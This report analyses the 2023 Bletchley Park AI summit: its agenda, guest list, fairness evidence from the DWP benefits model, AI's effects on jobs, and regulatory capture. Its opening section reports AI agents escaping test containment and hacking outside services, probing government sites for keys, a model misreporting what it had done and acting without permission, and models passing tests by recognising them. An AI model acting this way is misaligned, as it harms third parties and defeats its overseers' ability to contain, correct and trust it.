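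The evidence on loss of control comes mainly from a series of incidents at OpenAI. In July 2026, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 18 August 2026). OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack until a week later (Fortune, 1 September 2026). The companies suffered an intrusion similar to a criminal attack, but it was not misuse because no criminal directed the models. The incidents also contradict two of the reasons that Teo's group gave in 2023, because they showed that the models could carry out a series of steps and affect systems outside the laboratory.

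Some such incidents are weaker evidence than others. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked a third party's system. The model did the hacking itself, but it had internet access because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly.

OpenAI had a second escape on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live internet. It found a gap in the domain name filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. In its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI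 stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that agents had found developer keys for a Department of Education service, and had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. None of this appeared to expose nonpublic information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the education department's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

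The September escape is good evidence that a model can get around a restriction its developers were relying on, but weaker evidence of a goal opposed to human control. The agent's task was to search, so it may have found a forbidden way to search better. OpenAI did eventually stop the run, though TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that by October the company had decided to cut off internet access during frontier training. A catastrophic loss of control would require a system that people could not stop by any means and that had power over something much more important than a chatbot.

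OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence about the earliest step, unintended behaviour. The company had planned an October release but told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

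These faults would make an autonomous system hard to correct, since people cannot easily fix an action that the system has misreported. But they appeared in tests rather than in a disaster, and they do not show that the model had a long-term plan to gain power. The decision can also reassure people, because OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a more capable product. How reassuring it is depends on the tests, since a model that could recognise a test and behave well until it ended might have passed.

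## The inequality and injustice concerns left off the agenda

Bias, job loss and inequality involve two different complaints, though they usually appear in one list. One is about inequality, meaning who gains from AI, who loses, and how far apart they end up. The other is about injustice, which arises when someone wrongs a person or uses an unfair procedure to make a decision about them.

Inequality and injustice can each occur without the other. Suppose an insurer buys software that handles routine claims and stops replacing the clerks who leave. It honours every contract and doesn't discriminate by race, sex or age, but the savings go to its shareholders and a few well-paid specialists, so income inequality grows. Now suppose a shop uses face recognition to spot known thieves, and the software wrongly matches black customers more often than white ones. Guards stop the wrongly matched customers,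 search their bags and let them go. Nobody's income changes, but the shop has wronged the people it stopped.

Some philosophers think large inequalities are unjust in themselves, so they would object to the insurer too. The distinction still matters to a government because the remedies differ. An audit for discrimination would find nothing wrong at the insurer, and retraining or redistributive taxes would not help the customers.

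Financial loss and unequal treatment often occur together. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk prediction system wrongly identified thousands of families as fraudsters. The families lost money, and the authorities treated them unequally.

### The main kinds of harm

Fairness researchers usually distinguish allocative, representational and quality-of-service harms, all of which concern how a system treats different groups of people. The other harms in this table come from AI's wider effects on the economy and on who holds power.

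| Harm | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | A system gives some groups less of a benefit or more of a burden | A hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men |
| Representational | A system stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group | An image generator draws every nurse as a woman |
| Quality-of-service | A system works less well for some groups | A dictation program makes more errors with some accents |
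| Job loss and worse work | Employers need fewer people, or use AI to control them more closely | Software sets the pace of each worker in a warehouse |
| Unequal gains between countries | Income and useful services go mainly to countries that are already rich | A country pays foreign firms for AI and earns little from it |
| Concentrated wealth and power | A few firms control technology that everyone else depends on | A ministry cannot run its services without one company's model |

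Concentrated power can make the other harms worse. If all the lenders in a city buy the same model, they may all refuse the same person for the same mistaken reason, whereas if each used its own model, an applicant misjudged by one lender could go to another.

Language, as well as income, contributes to the gap between countries. Where few people use AI, as in much of Africa, developers have less commercial reason to make their products work in local languages, so people there have less reason to use the products.

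Researchers outside AI ethics also raise these concerns. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 academic works and sorts the large-scale risks they describe into 13 categories, including loss of control, discrimination, economic disruption and concentrated power. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter calling for a pause. The review records which risks researchers worry about but does not assess how plausible each one is.

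### What a selection rate measures

The simplest test for allocative harm compares how often a system selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 60 of the men and 36 of the women. Dividing the women's selection rate (36%) by the men's (60%) gives a ratio of 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The tool would have had to pass at least 48 women to reach 0.8.

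The ratio doesn't show the size of the gap between the two rates. Rates of 5% and 3% also give 0.6, although they differ by only two percentage points instead of 24. The result also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. At these rates, the tool rejects 95% of men and 97% of women, so by rejections the groups look almost equal.

Small samples can mislead too. If the tool passes three of five men and nine of 25 women, the ratio is again 0.6, but it would be 0.9 if one fewer man had passed.

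More importantly, the ratio doesn't measure whether the decisions were right. A tool could choose 60 men carefully and 48 women at random, and it would meet the four-fifths rule while turning away many of the best-qualified women. The ratio also doesn't count people who never applied or show whether a rejected applicant could get a person to reconsider.

### Fraud checks on Universal Credit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published detailed fairness tests of one of its own systems. People who make a new claim for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to cover bills until their first regular payment. DWP used to require a face-to-face meeting first, as Trendall (2026) recounts in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. After applications moved online, the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected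 fraudulent claims in roughly 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. DWP brought in several new controls, including a machine-learning model in 2021.

According to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model learns from the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. It refers high-risk requests to a member of staff, who looks at the evidence and decides whether to pay. Staff don't see the risk score, and DWP mixes in control cases without telling staff which referrals came from the model. These are sensible precautions against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

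DWP's first fairness analysis, from February 2024, became public only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, requested it under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had redacted the details, so readers could not tell which groups were disadvantaged.

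The second analysis, a fairness assessment that DWP published in July 2025 as *Universal Credit Advances Model*, was much more open. It covered the requests that the model had scored between April 2024 and March 2025, with at most one request per claimant. For each group, analysts measured how often the model referred a request as high risk, and how often a referral was correct, meaning that staff then refused the advance. They divided each rate by that of a comparison group. Borrowing the four-fifths rule, they called a difference "notable" if the ratio fell below 0.80 or above 1.25.

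| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
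| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for people aged 66 and over deserves the least weight, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit and they made up only 0.1% of the observations. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more worrying. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were much less likely to be correct.

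Whether the model treated non-UK nationals fairly depends on what counts as fair. Its flags were about as likely to be correct for them as for UK nationals, but an honest applicant cares about the chance of being flagged at all. Suppose, with invented starting figures, that the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals, and that half of those flags are correct, so staff clear the other 50. On DWP's ratios, the model would flag 227 of every 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, and staff would clear about 117. With other starting figures, non-UK nationals would still be more than twice as likely to be flagged and then cleared.

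DWP used yet another standard, treating a result as good if both measures moved in the same direction, because it reasoned that the model was then responding to differences in fraud. Couples passed this test because the model referred them less often and its referrals were less often correct. But a flagged couple was only about a quarter as likely as a flagged single claimant to be refused. On the same invented figures, staff would clear about 73 couples for every 50 single claimants. Couples would be worse off by this measure whenever more than about a fifth of the flags on single claimants were correct.

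All these measures also count a refusal by staff as proof of fraud. If staff are harsher on some groups, the model's referrals of those groups will look more accurate than they are, and a model trained on past decisions may learn the same bias.

The largest gap in DWP's assessment is that it has no results for ethnicity, sex or religion. DWP uses its equality survey only when at least 70% of a group has answered, and too few flagged claimants had done so. Age was therefore the only legally protected characteristic it claimed to have measured. It did not count nationality as one, although the Equality Act defines race to include nationality. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's warning to MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

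DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. Its case has some force, since checking everyone would burden every honest claimant, and the model found fraud 2.9 times as efficiently as a random sample did. Fraudsters also lie about their circumstances, so a high referral rate for a group does not show that its real members commit more fraud. When staff approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day, the same as for other fraud checks. But the median does not show how long the longest waits were, and even a day matters to someone who has asked for an advance because they cannot pay for food.

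The benefits were also small. DWP's most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff rejected. DWP did not answer when journalists asked whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. Given these figures, Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project questioned whether the model was proportionate.

The evidence therefore points to a real harm, but one far less serious than what happened to the Dutch families. The model put many honest older people and non-UK nationals through extra checks, and most of those whom staff approved got their money a day late. If the extra checks were unfair, this is a fairly clear case of injustice with little effect on incomes.

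Outside scrutiny has had mixed results. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*, a committee of MPs found that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and DWP then committed to publishing its analysis of bias. According to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain closed its inquiry in August after DWP assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can infer nationality from other details.

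In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures for any group. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing another model, which would choose existing claims for review. DWP said staff would still make every decision.

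### What AI has done to employment so far

Economists have not found large job losses across the economy, but evidence is growing that young workers in the United States are having trouble. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which handles wages for many American employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

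Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where AI mainly helps people do their work.

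Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect than the ADP data. Interest rates are another possible cause. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT, around the time the Federal Reserve started raising rates sharply. Advertisements for junior and senior roles fell roughly in parallel.

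*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the payroll study by its three authors, replies that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and remains after controlling for exposure to rate increases. It adds that interest rates alone would not predict a decline concentrated among young people in jobs that AI automates. This is a good reply, though it doesn't rule out a mixture of causes.

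Public data partly support the concern that young workers are losing ground in jobs exposed to generative AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares young and older workers in exposed and other jobs. In administrative records up to the end of 2025, young workers' relative position in exposed industries worsened by about 16%. In a national survey up to September 2026, their relative position in exposed occupations worsened by about 12%. Under another method, the survey estimate fell to about 2% and was not distinguishable from zero.

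Meng and Chen also found declines of similar size after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI. Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs then too, which does not seem to have happened this time. Meng and Chen conclude that young people probably have less access to exposed jobs, but that they cannot attribute this to AI from their data.

The best evidence that chatbots have had little effect on earnings and hours comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official employment records. Most employers encouraged chatbot use, and many workers had new tasks because of it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a later version of the study, found essentially no effect on earnings or recorded hours and ruled out effects larger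 than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The same was true for heavy users and early-career jobs.

The Danish study has an advantage over the American ones because it measures who uses AI instead of inferring exposure from job titles. But it covers only the first two years, and models have improved greatly since. Comparing workplaces that adopt AI with those that don't can also miss changes that affect both, such as employers everywhere delaying hiring because they expect AI to improve. Denmark and the United States may also differ.

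If AI is part of the cause, the American findings would show inequality without an obvious injustice. An employer that advertises fewer junior posts has not necessarily wronged any particular graduate. Older workers keep their jobs, the employer saves money, and the people who would have been hired never find out. The effects may also differ by sex, since Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that women are more exposed to AI on average.

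### Why tests of a model miss these harms

Tests before release measure what a model can do. They can catch some of the harms described here, since a developer can compare a chatbot's accuracy in different languages or check the images it generates for stereotypes. But most allocative and economic harms depend on how an organisation uses the model.

A test of the welfare model's ability to find fraud, for example, would have been encouraging, because the model did much better than chance. DWP found the disparities by comparing real requests with real decisions over a year, and it could not test for disparities by ethnicity because it lacked the data. The harm also depends on the threshold at which DWP refers a request, how quickly staff deal with it, and how much money the applicant has in the meantime, none of which is a property of the model. The same scores would do much more damage if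 DWP used them to stop payments automatically.

Effects on employment are even harder to predict from a laboratory test, which can measure whether a model can write a routine report but not whether an employer will still hire someone to write one. Two firms can buy the same model, and one may use it to replace trainees while the other uses it to help them learn faster. This choice seems to matter, since in the American payroll data, jobs exposed to AI declined mainly where people used it to automate work.

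This is why the participants in Marietje Schaake's roundtable at Bletchley Park asked for evaluations of how people use models in practice. Fry (2025) makes a broader criticism in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*. Before regulators can rank risks, they have to decide who might be harmed and how much harm is tolerable. Fry argues that these decisions tend to reproduce existing views about whose interests matter most, and so leave out marginalised groups. Regulators with limited staff do have to set priorities, and ranking by risk need not exclude social harms. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies many systems used in employment and essential services as high-risk. Fry's criticism applies more strongly when officials sort systems by capability and generality, as they did for the summit's agenda.

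A claimant who is refused an advance can challenge the decision in the ordinary way or apply again, but DWP has no separate process for challenging the model's referral. As a precaution against automation bias, staff aren't told which cases the model sent them, so they cannot tell a claimant that it was involved. This makes it harder for claimants to find out that an algorithm singled them out.

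## Who was invited and who defined the risks

Few people at Bletchley Park represented the workers and claimants whom such systems affect. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained about this in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Three British groups coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns to give communities more say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online.

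In the full text, which the TUC published, the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and they described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited". They thought the summit focused too much on remote existential risks when algorithms were already getting people fired and lenders were unfairly profiling applicants by identity or postcode. They also mentioned biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and large technology companies squeezing out small businesses and artists.

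They asked that people with a wide range of expertise and the communities most exposed to harm have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not propose a particular law or ask Sunak to drop frontier AI as a topic. They argued that dealing with present problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

The objection to who was invited and the objection to which risks were chosen are separate, and either could be right without the other. A union official invited to every roundtable might still have agreed that biological attacks should come first, and a few civil servants working alone could have drafted an agenda focused on bias and job loss.

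Some of the signatories had advised the government. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, these included Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, interim chair of another official advisory board until the government disbanded it that September. The International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 191 million members, also signed, though this doesn't mean that anyone consulted those members. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, called the exclusion of workers' voices "shameful".

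### The guest list

The UK government's published list of confirmed attendees, updated on 31 October, includes 120 bodies besides the British government. Officials put universities and civil society under one heading with 46 entries, so separating them takes some judgment.

| Type of body | Number |
|---|---|
| Governments other than Britain's | 27 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 |
| Universities and their institutes | 18 |
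| Academies and other research bodies | 8 |
| Think tanks, campaign groups, funders and similar organisations | 20 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 |

The governments came from every inhabited continent. Nine were from Europe, counting Türkiye and Ukraine, nine from Asia and the Pacific, three from the Middle East, three from Africa, two from North America and one, Brazil, from Latin America. CSIS noted that nine of the countries, including China, Nigeria, Indonesia and Kenya, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. In this respect the summit was more inclusive than some of the forums to which British officials had assigned societal harms.

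The other guests were much less geographically varied. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. About 35 of the 46 universities, research bodies and civil society organisations were American or British, and only one was African.

The list included no trade unions or consumer groups. It did include techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, and the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had founded that summer. Critics of the narrow agenda were also invited. The civil society guests included about as many organisations concerned with rights and present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, as ones concerned mainly with catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical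 of the technology industry, signed the open letter and also attended.

A list of organisations doesn't show how many delegates each one sent or how much influence they had. On the second day Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's executive director, told ministers and company executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". She accepted that the discussion benefited from several perspectives, but wanted people without a direct conflict of interest to lead it (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

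Twelve civil society participants made a similar complaint in a joint statement that the AI Now Institute published. They included Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the roundtable on society, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The signatories described themselves as "a limited few" who could not speak for the communities that AI affects, and asked for more people from outside the Global North. So the procedural complaint had support inside the summit, including from people who took catastrophic risk seriously.

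In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the government replied that an "unprecedented range of attendees" had taken part, and that the governments behind the Bletchley Declaration represented most of the world's population. Ministers can reasonably claim to represent workers as well as employers, but they also represent the shareholders and employees of AI companies, and those companies attended in their own right.

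### Events outside Bletchley Park

The UK government consulted more widely before the summit than the guest list suggests. It held 24 public events and organised some of them with six partners, including techUK, the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. None of the six represented workers. Ministers attended most of the events, and hundreds of people and organisations took part. Officials wrote that the views they heard had "helped shape the conversation", but they didn't identify any resulting change to the agenda, so it is hard to tell how much influence the participants had.

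Civil society also held its own events. On 31 October, 150 people met in London for the AI and Society Forum, which aimed to write an alternative agenda. Coldicutt (2023), in *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires*, lists sessions on racial bias, labour organising, the use of AI at borders and global inequality. Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister, joined for a side conversation.

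The largest parallel event was the AI Fringe, which ran from 30 October to 3 November in London and elsewhere in Britain. Its fourth day covered work, law and bias, safety cultures and democracy, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023). The organisers described it as a complement to the summit rather than a protest against it. Their partners included Google DeepMind, techUK and Faculty, a British AI company, all of which were also on the Bletchley Park list, unlike many of the civil society groups in London that week.

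Connected by Data tested a way of involving the public at the Fringe. It brought together 11 people from across England, most of whom had known little about AI, to attend sessions, question experts and deliberate for four days. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports their seven recommendations, including a global governing body for AI, a retraining fund that employers might pay into, and something like a flight recorder for AI models, which investigators could open after an accident.

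The panel wanted to hear more about current harms, climate, the power of technologists and "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". Its eleven members evidently did not feel they had to choose between the narrow and the broad framing. A panel that small cannot represent a country, and one of the open letter's coordinators had organised it.

These events came too late to change the summit, because the government had published the first day's programme two weeks earlier. They could still influence later policy, but they gave participants no part in the declaration or the testing agreement.

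### Harris on the word "existential"

Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. Her speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons that could endanger millions of people. She called these threats "profound" and said they demanded global action. She then turned to harms that "to many people, also feel existential". She described an older person who loses a healthcare plan, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

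She argues that people can judge the severity of a harm from the position of the person who suffers it. A government that looks only at the total damage to society will rank one wrongful imprisonment near the bottom of its list, but the father may lose almost everything, and the safety of the rest of humanity does not console him. The total leaves out how much each victim loses, which matters as well as the number of victims.

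This is a good reason to take individual harms seriously, but it makes "existential" less useful as a category, since a fatal car crash is existential for the driver in the same sense. People who might die in an AI catastrophe can also judge it from their own position, and each would lose at least as much as the imprisoned father. Harris's test therefore gives weight to both kinds of harm but does not show which a government should address first.

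Harris asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", without arguing that catastrophes matter less. In the same speech, she announced an American AI Safety Institute. She also announced that ten philanthropies had committed $200 million to aims such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. At Bletchley Park the next day, she praised Sunak's "great leadership" in bringing governments and technology companies together (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*).

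Her argument also supports the procedural complaint. If the severity of a harm depends partly on what it is like for the victims, officials need to learn what it is like from them or from someone who knows their circumstances. An engineer may know why a facial recognition system misidentified a man without knowing how the month he spent in prison as a result affected him.

### Did AI companies capture the agenda?

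Some critics thought that the companies had done more than take up too many seats. The open letter's signatories pointed out that "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules" were building the frontier systems. This suggests an argument in three steps:

1. The companies that build frontier AI helped to define its risks.
2. Their definition favours rules that they can easily meet.
3. The agenda therefore served the companies.

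Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, describe regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare above public welfare. They also regard industry participation as an important part of policymaking, so evidence that companies took part does not by itself show capture.

There is good evidence that AI companies helped to define the risks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in May 2023. They discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. According to the New Statesman (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. The companies helped to persuade Sunak, but the theory of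 loss of control is older than any of their current products, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the idea of a British summit to a House of Lords committee in 2018.

Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) described connections that the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and its advisers had to AI companies and effective altruism. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Entrepreneur First, a firm Matt Clifford co-founded. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and had advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to effective altruism, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Google had given $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio directed.

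The article is hostile and doesn't identify a decision that any of these people made for private benefit. Its most useful finding is that the technology department did not explain how its conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice. The connections show that people with similar beliefs and funders were close to the government, which may have made catastrophic risk seem more central than it would have to a more varied group. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy organisation, makes this milder criticism, arguing that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future, receive "outsized resources".

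Funding from effective altruists is also weak evidence that the recipients serve AI companies. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, criticised the effective altruist network as an obstacle to the industry. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential but posed "unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work to manage them.

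The narrow framing favours rules such as safety testing, which large companies can more easily afford. A £1 million safety test would add 1% to the cost of a model that took £100 million to train, but 20% to the cost of one that took £5 million. Participants in the government's own events warned that complex rules could favour technology giants over smaller firms. The narrow framing also leaves out rules for products already on sale, such as hiring software, and it leaves out the concentration of chips, data and cloud computing, which Kak raised at the summit.

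On the other hand, a rule limited to frontier AI would exempt the £5 million model and fall mainly on the largest companies. If governments took loss of control seriously enough, they might pause or prohibit those companies' most valuable research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but the AI Now Institute notes that within fifteen months he was lobbying against what it calls a minor safety provision. This suggests that safety rules are not mainly a burden on his competitors.

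A better version of the argument is that the companies wanted to avoid binding rules, and that focusing on a future danger gave them time. This fits the concerns of the 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, who worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided regulation. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a way industry influences policy. The argument also fits the outcome of the summit, where companies agreed to voluntary testing. Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate something "we don't yet fully understand", Computer Weekly reported.

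But the government had already decided in March, before Sunak met the three chief executives, not to introduce new legislation at first. That decision covered bias and privacy as well as catastrophic risks. The narrow agenda therefore cannot have caused the decision, though it may have made it easier to defend.

The summit's agenda probably helped some AI companies. A summit about frontier AI gave the companies building it publicity, access to ministers and a reputation for responsibility. It was less welcome for Meta. CSIS observed that delegates' scepticism about openly released models seemed aimed almost entirely at Meta's Llama 2. The agenda suited companies that kept their models closed better than it suited the industry as a whole. Businesses that contributed to the AI Fringe's final paper even asked the government to prioritise public concerns about AI's present effects, while also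 making provision for existential risks.

An agenda can benefit a company without the company having captured it. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited regulation, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, while bootleggers supported the same bans for profit. Companies can make use of sincere people, so the advocates' sincerity doesn't rule out capture. But the companies' gains don't show that the advocates are wrong about the danger.

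AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the most systematic attempt to measure capture, examined 100 articles about four events, including the Bletchley Park summit, and found 249 cases that matched one of 27 patterns of capture. This is evidence that reporters often described such influence, but it too doesn't show how often the influence changed a government's decision.

Sunak's later career has added to the suspicion. In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments dealt with his request to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). He made the request almost two years after the summit and more than a year after he left office, so it is very weak evidence about his motives in 2023.

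### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the summit can point out that many people who warned of extinction had no commercial interest in doing so. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google before he signed the Statement on AI Risk, and many other signatories were academics. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that technology executives are prominent in the debate probably because they were already powerful, and that they are not its only participants. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported that more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and experts called for international "red lines" on AI in September 2025. An OpenAI co-founder was among them, but most had no obvious commercial reason to sign. This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses catastrophic risk as marketing, but it answers the complaint about procedure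 less well, because academics who fear extinction cannot speak for warehouse workers.

The companies also had knowledge that governments needed. In 2023 they were almost the only organisations able to test their most advanced models, so a summit on frontier AI without them would have made little sense. Governments' dependence on the companies also makes capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the result. Governments can reduce the problem by hiring their own experts, as Britain began to do with its £100 million taskforce. The companies' expertise in how a model works also has limits, since a union may know more about how a warehouse uses it.

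Clifford defended the small guest list by citing the size of the venue and the aim of a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes the same conflict between broad participation and keeping the group small enough to reach concrete outcomes, and suggests a separate track for each. Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, argued in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) that the alternative to this summit was no summit. He may be right, given how difficult it was to get China and the United States to sign the same declaration. But giving a union one seat, alongside the 40 for industry, would hardly have prevented an agreement.

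Later summits suggest that a summit's size matters less than who controls its agenda. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, put attendance at the 2026 summit in New Delhi at 600,000, compared with about 100 at Bletchley Park, yet critics complained of corporate capture. Civil society could not attend on the day India's prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, call it a "participation paradox" that organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but rarely let it help set the agenda.

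## The argument for a narrow agenda

An agenda can be right even if the wrong people drew it up. British officials never set out their case for this one as a formal argument, but the scope document and Rishi Sunak's speeches contain five premises:

1. Some risks from AI cross every border, so governments have to act on them together.
2. No existing forum was dealing with those risks.
3. Other forums and national laws were already handling bias, misinformation and automation.
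4. A two-day meeting can deal with only a few subjects.
5. A narrow subject could bring in China as well as the United States.

Officials concluded that the summit should concentrate on misuse and loss of control.

A minister could accept the argument even if they thought biased software was a worse problem than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. This makes it harder to refute than a claim about priorities, but it also makes the argument depend heavily on someone else handling bias and automation. If nobody was, the other premises show only that misuse and loss of control deserved some of the summit's time, not most of it.

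### Risks that cross borders

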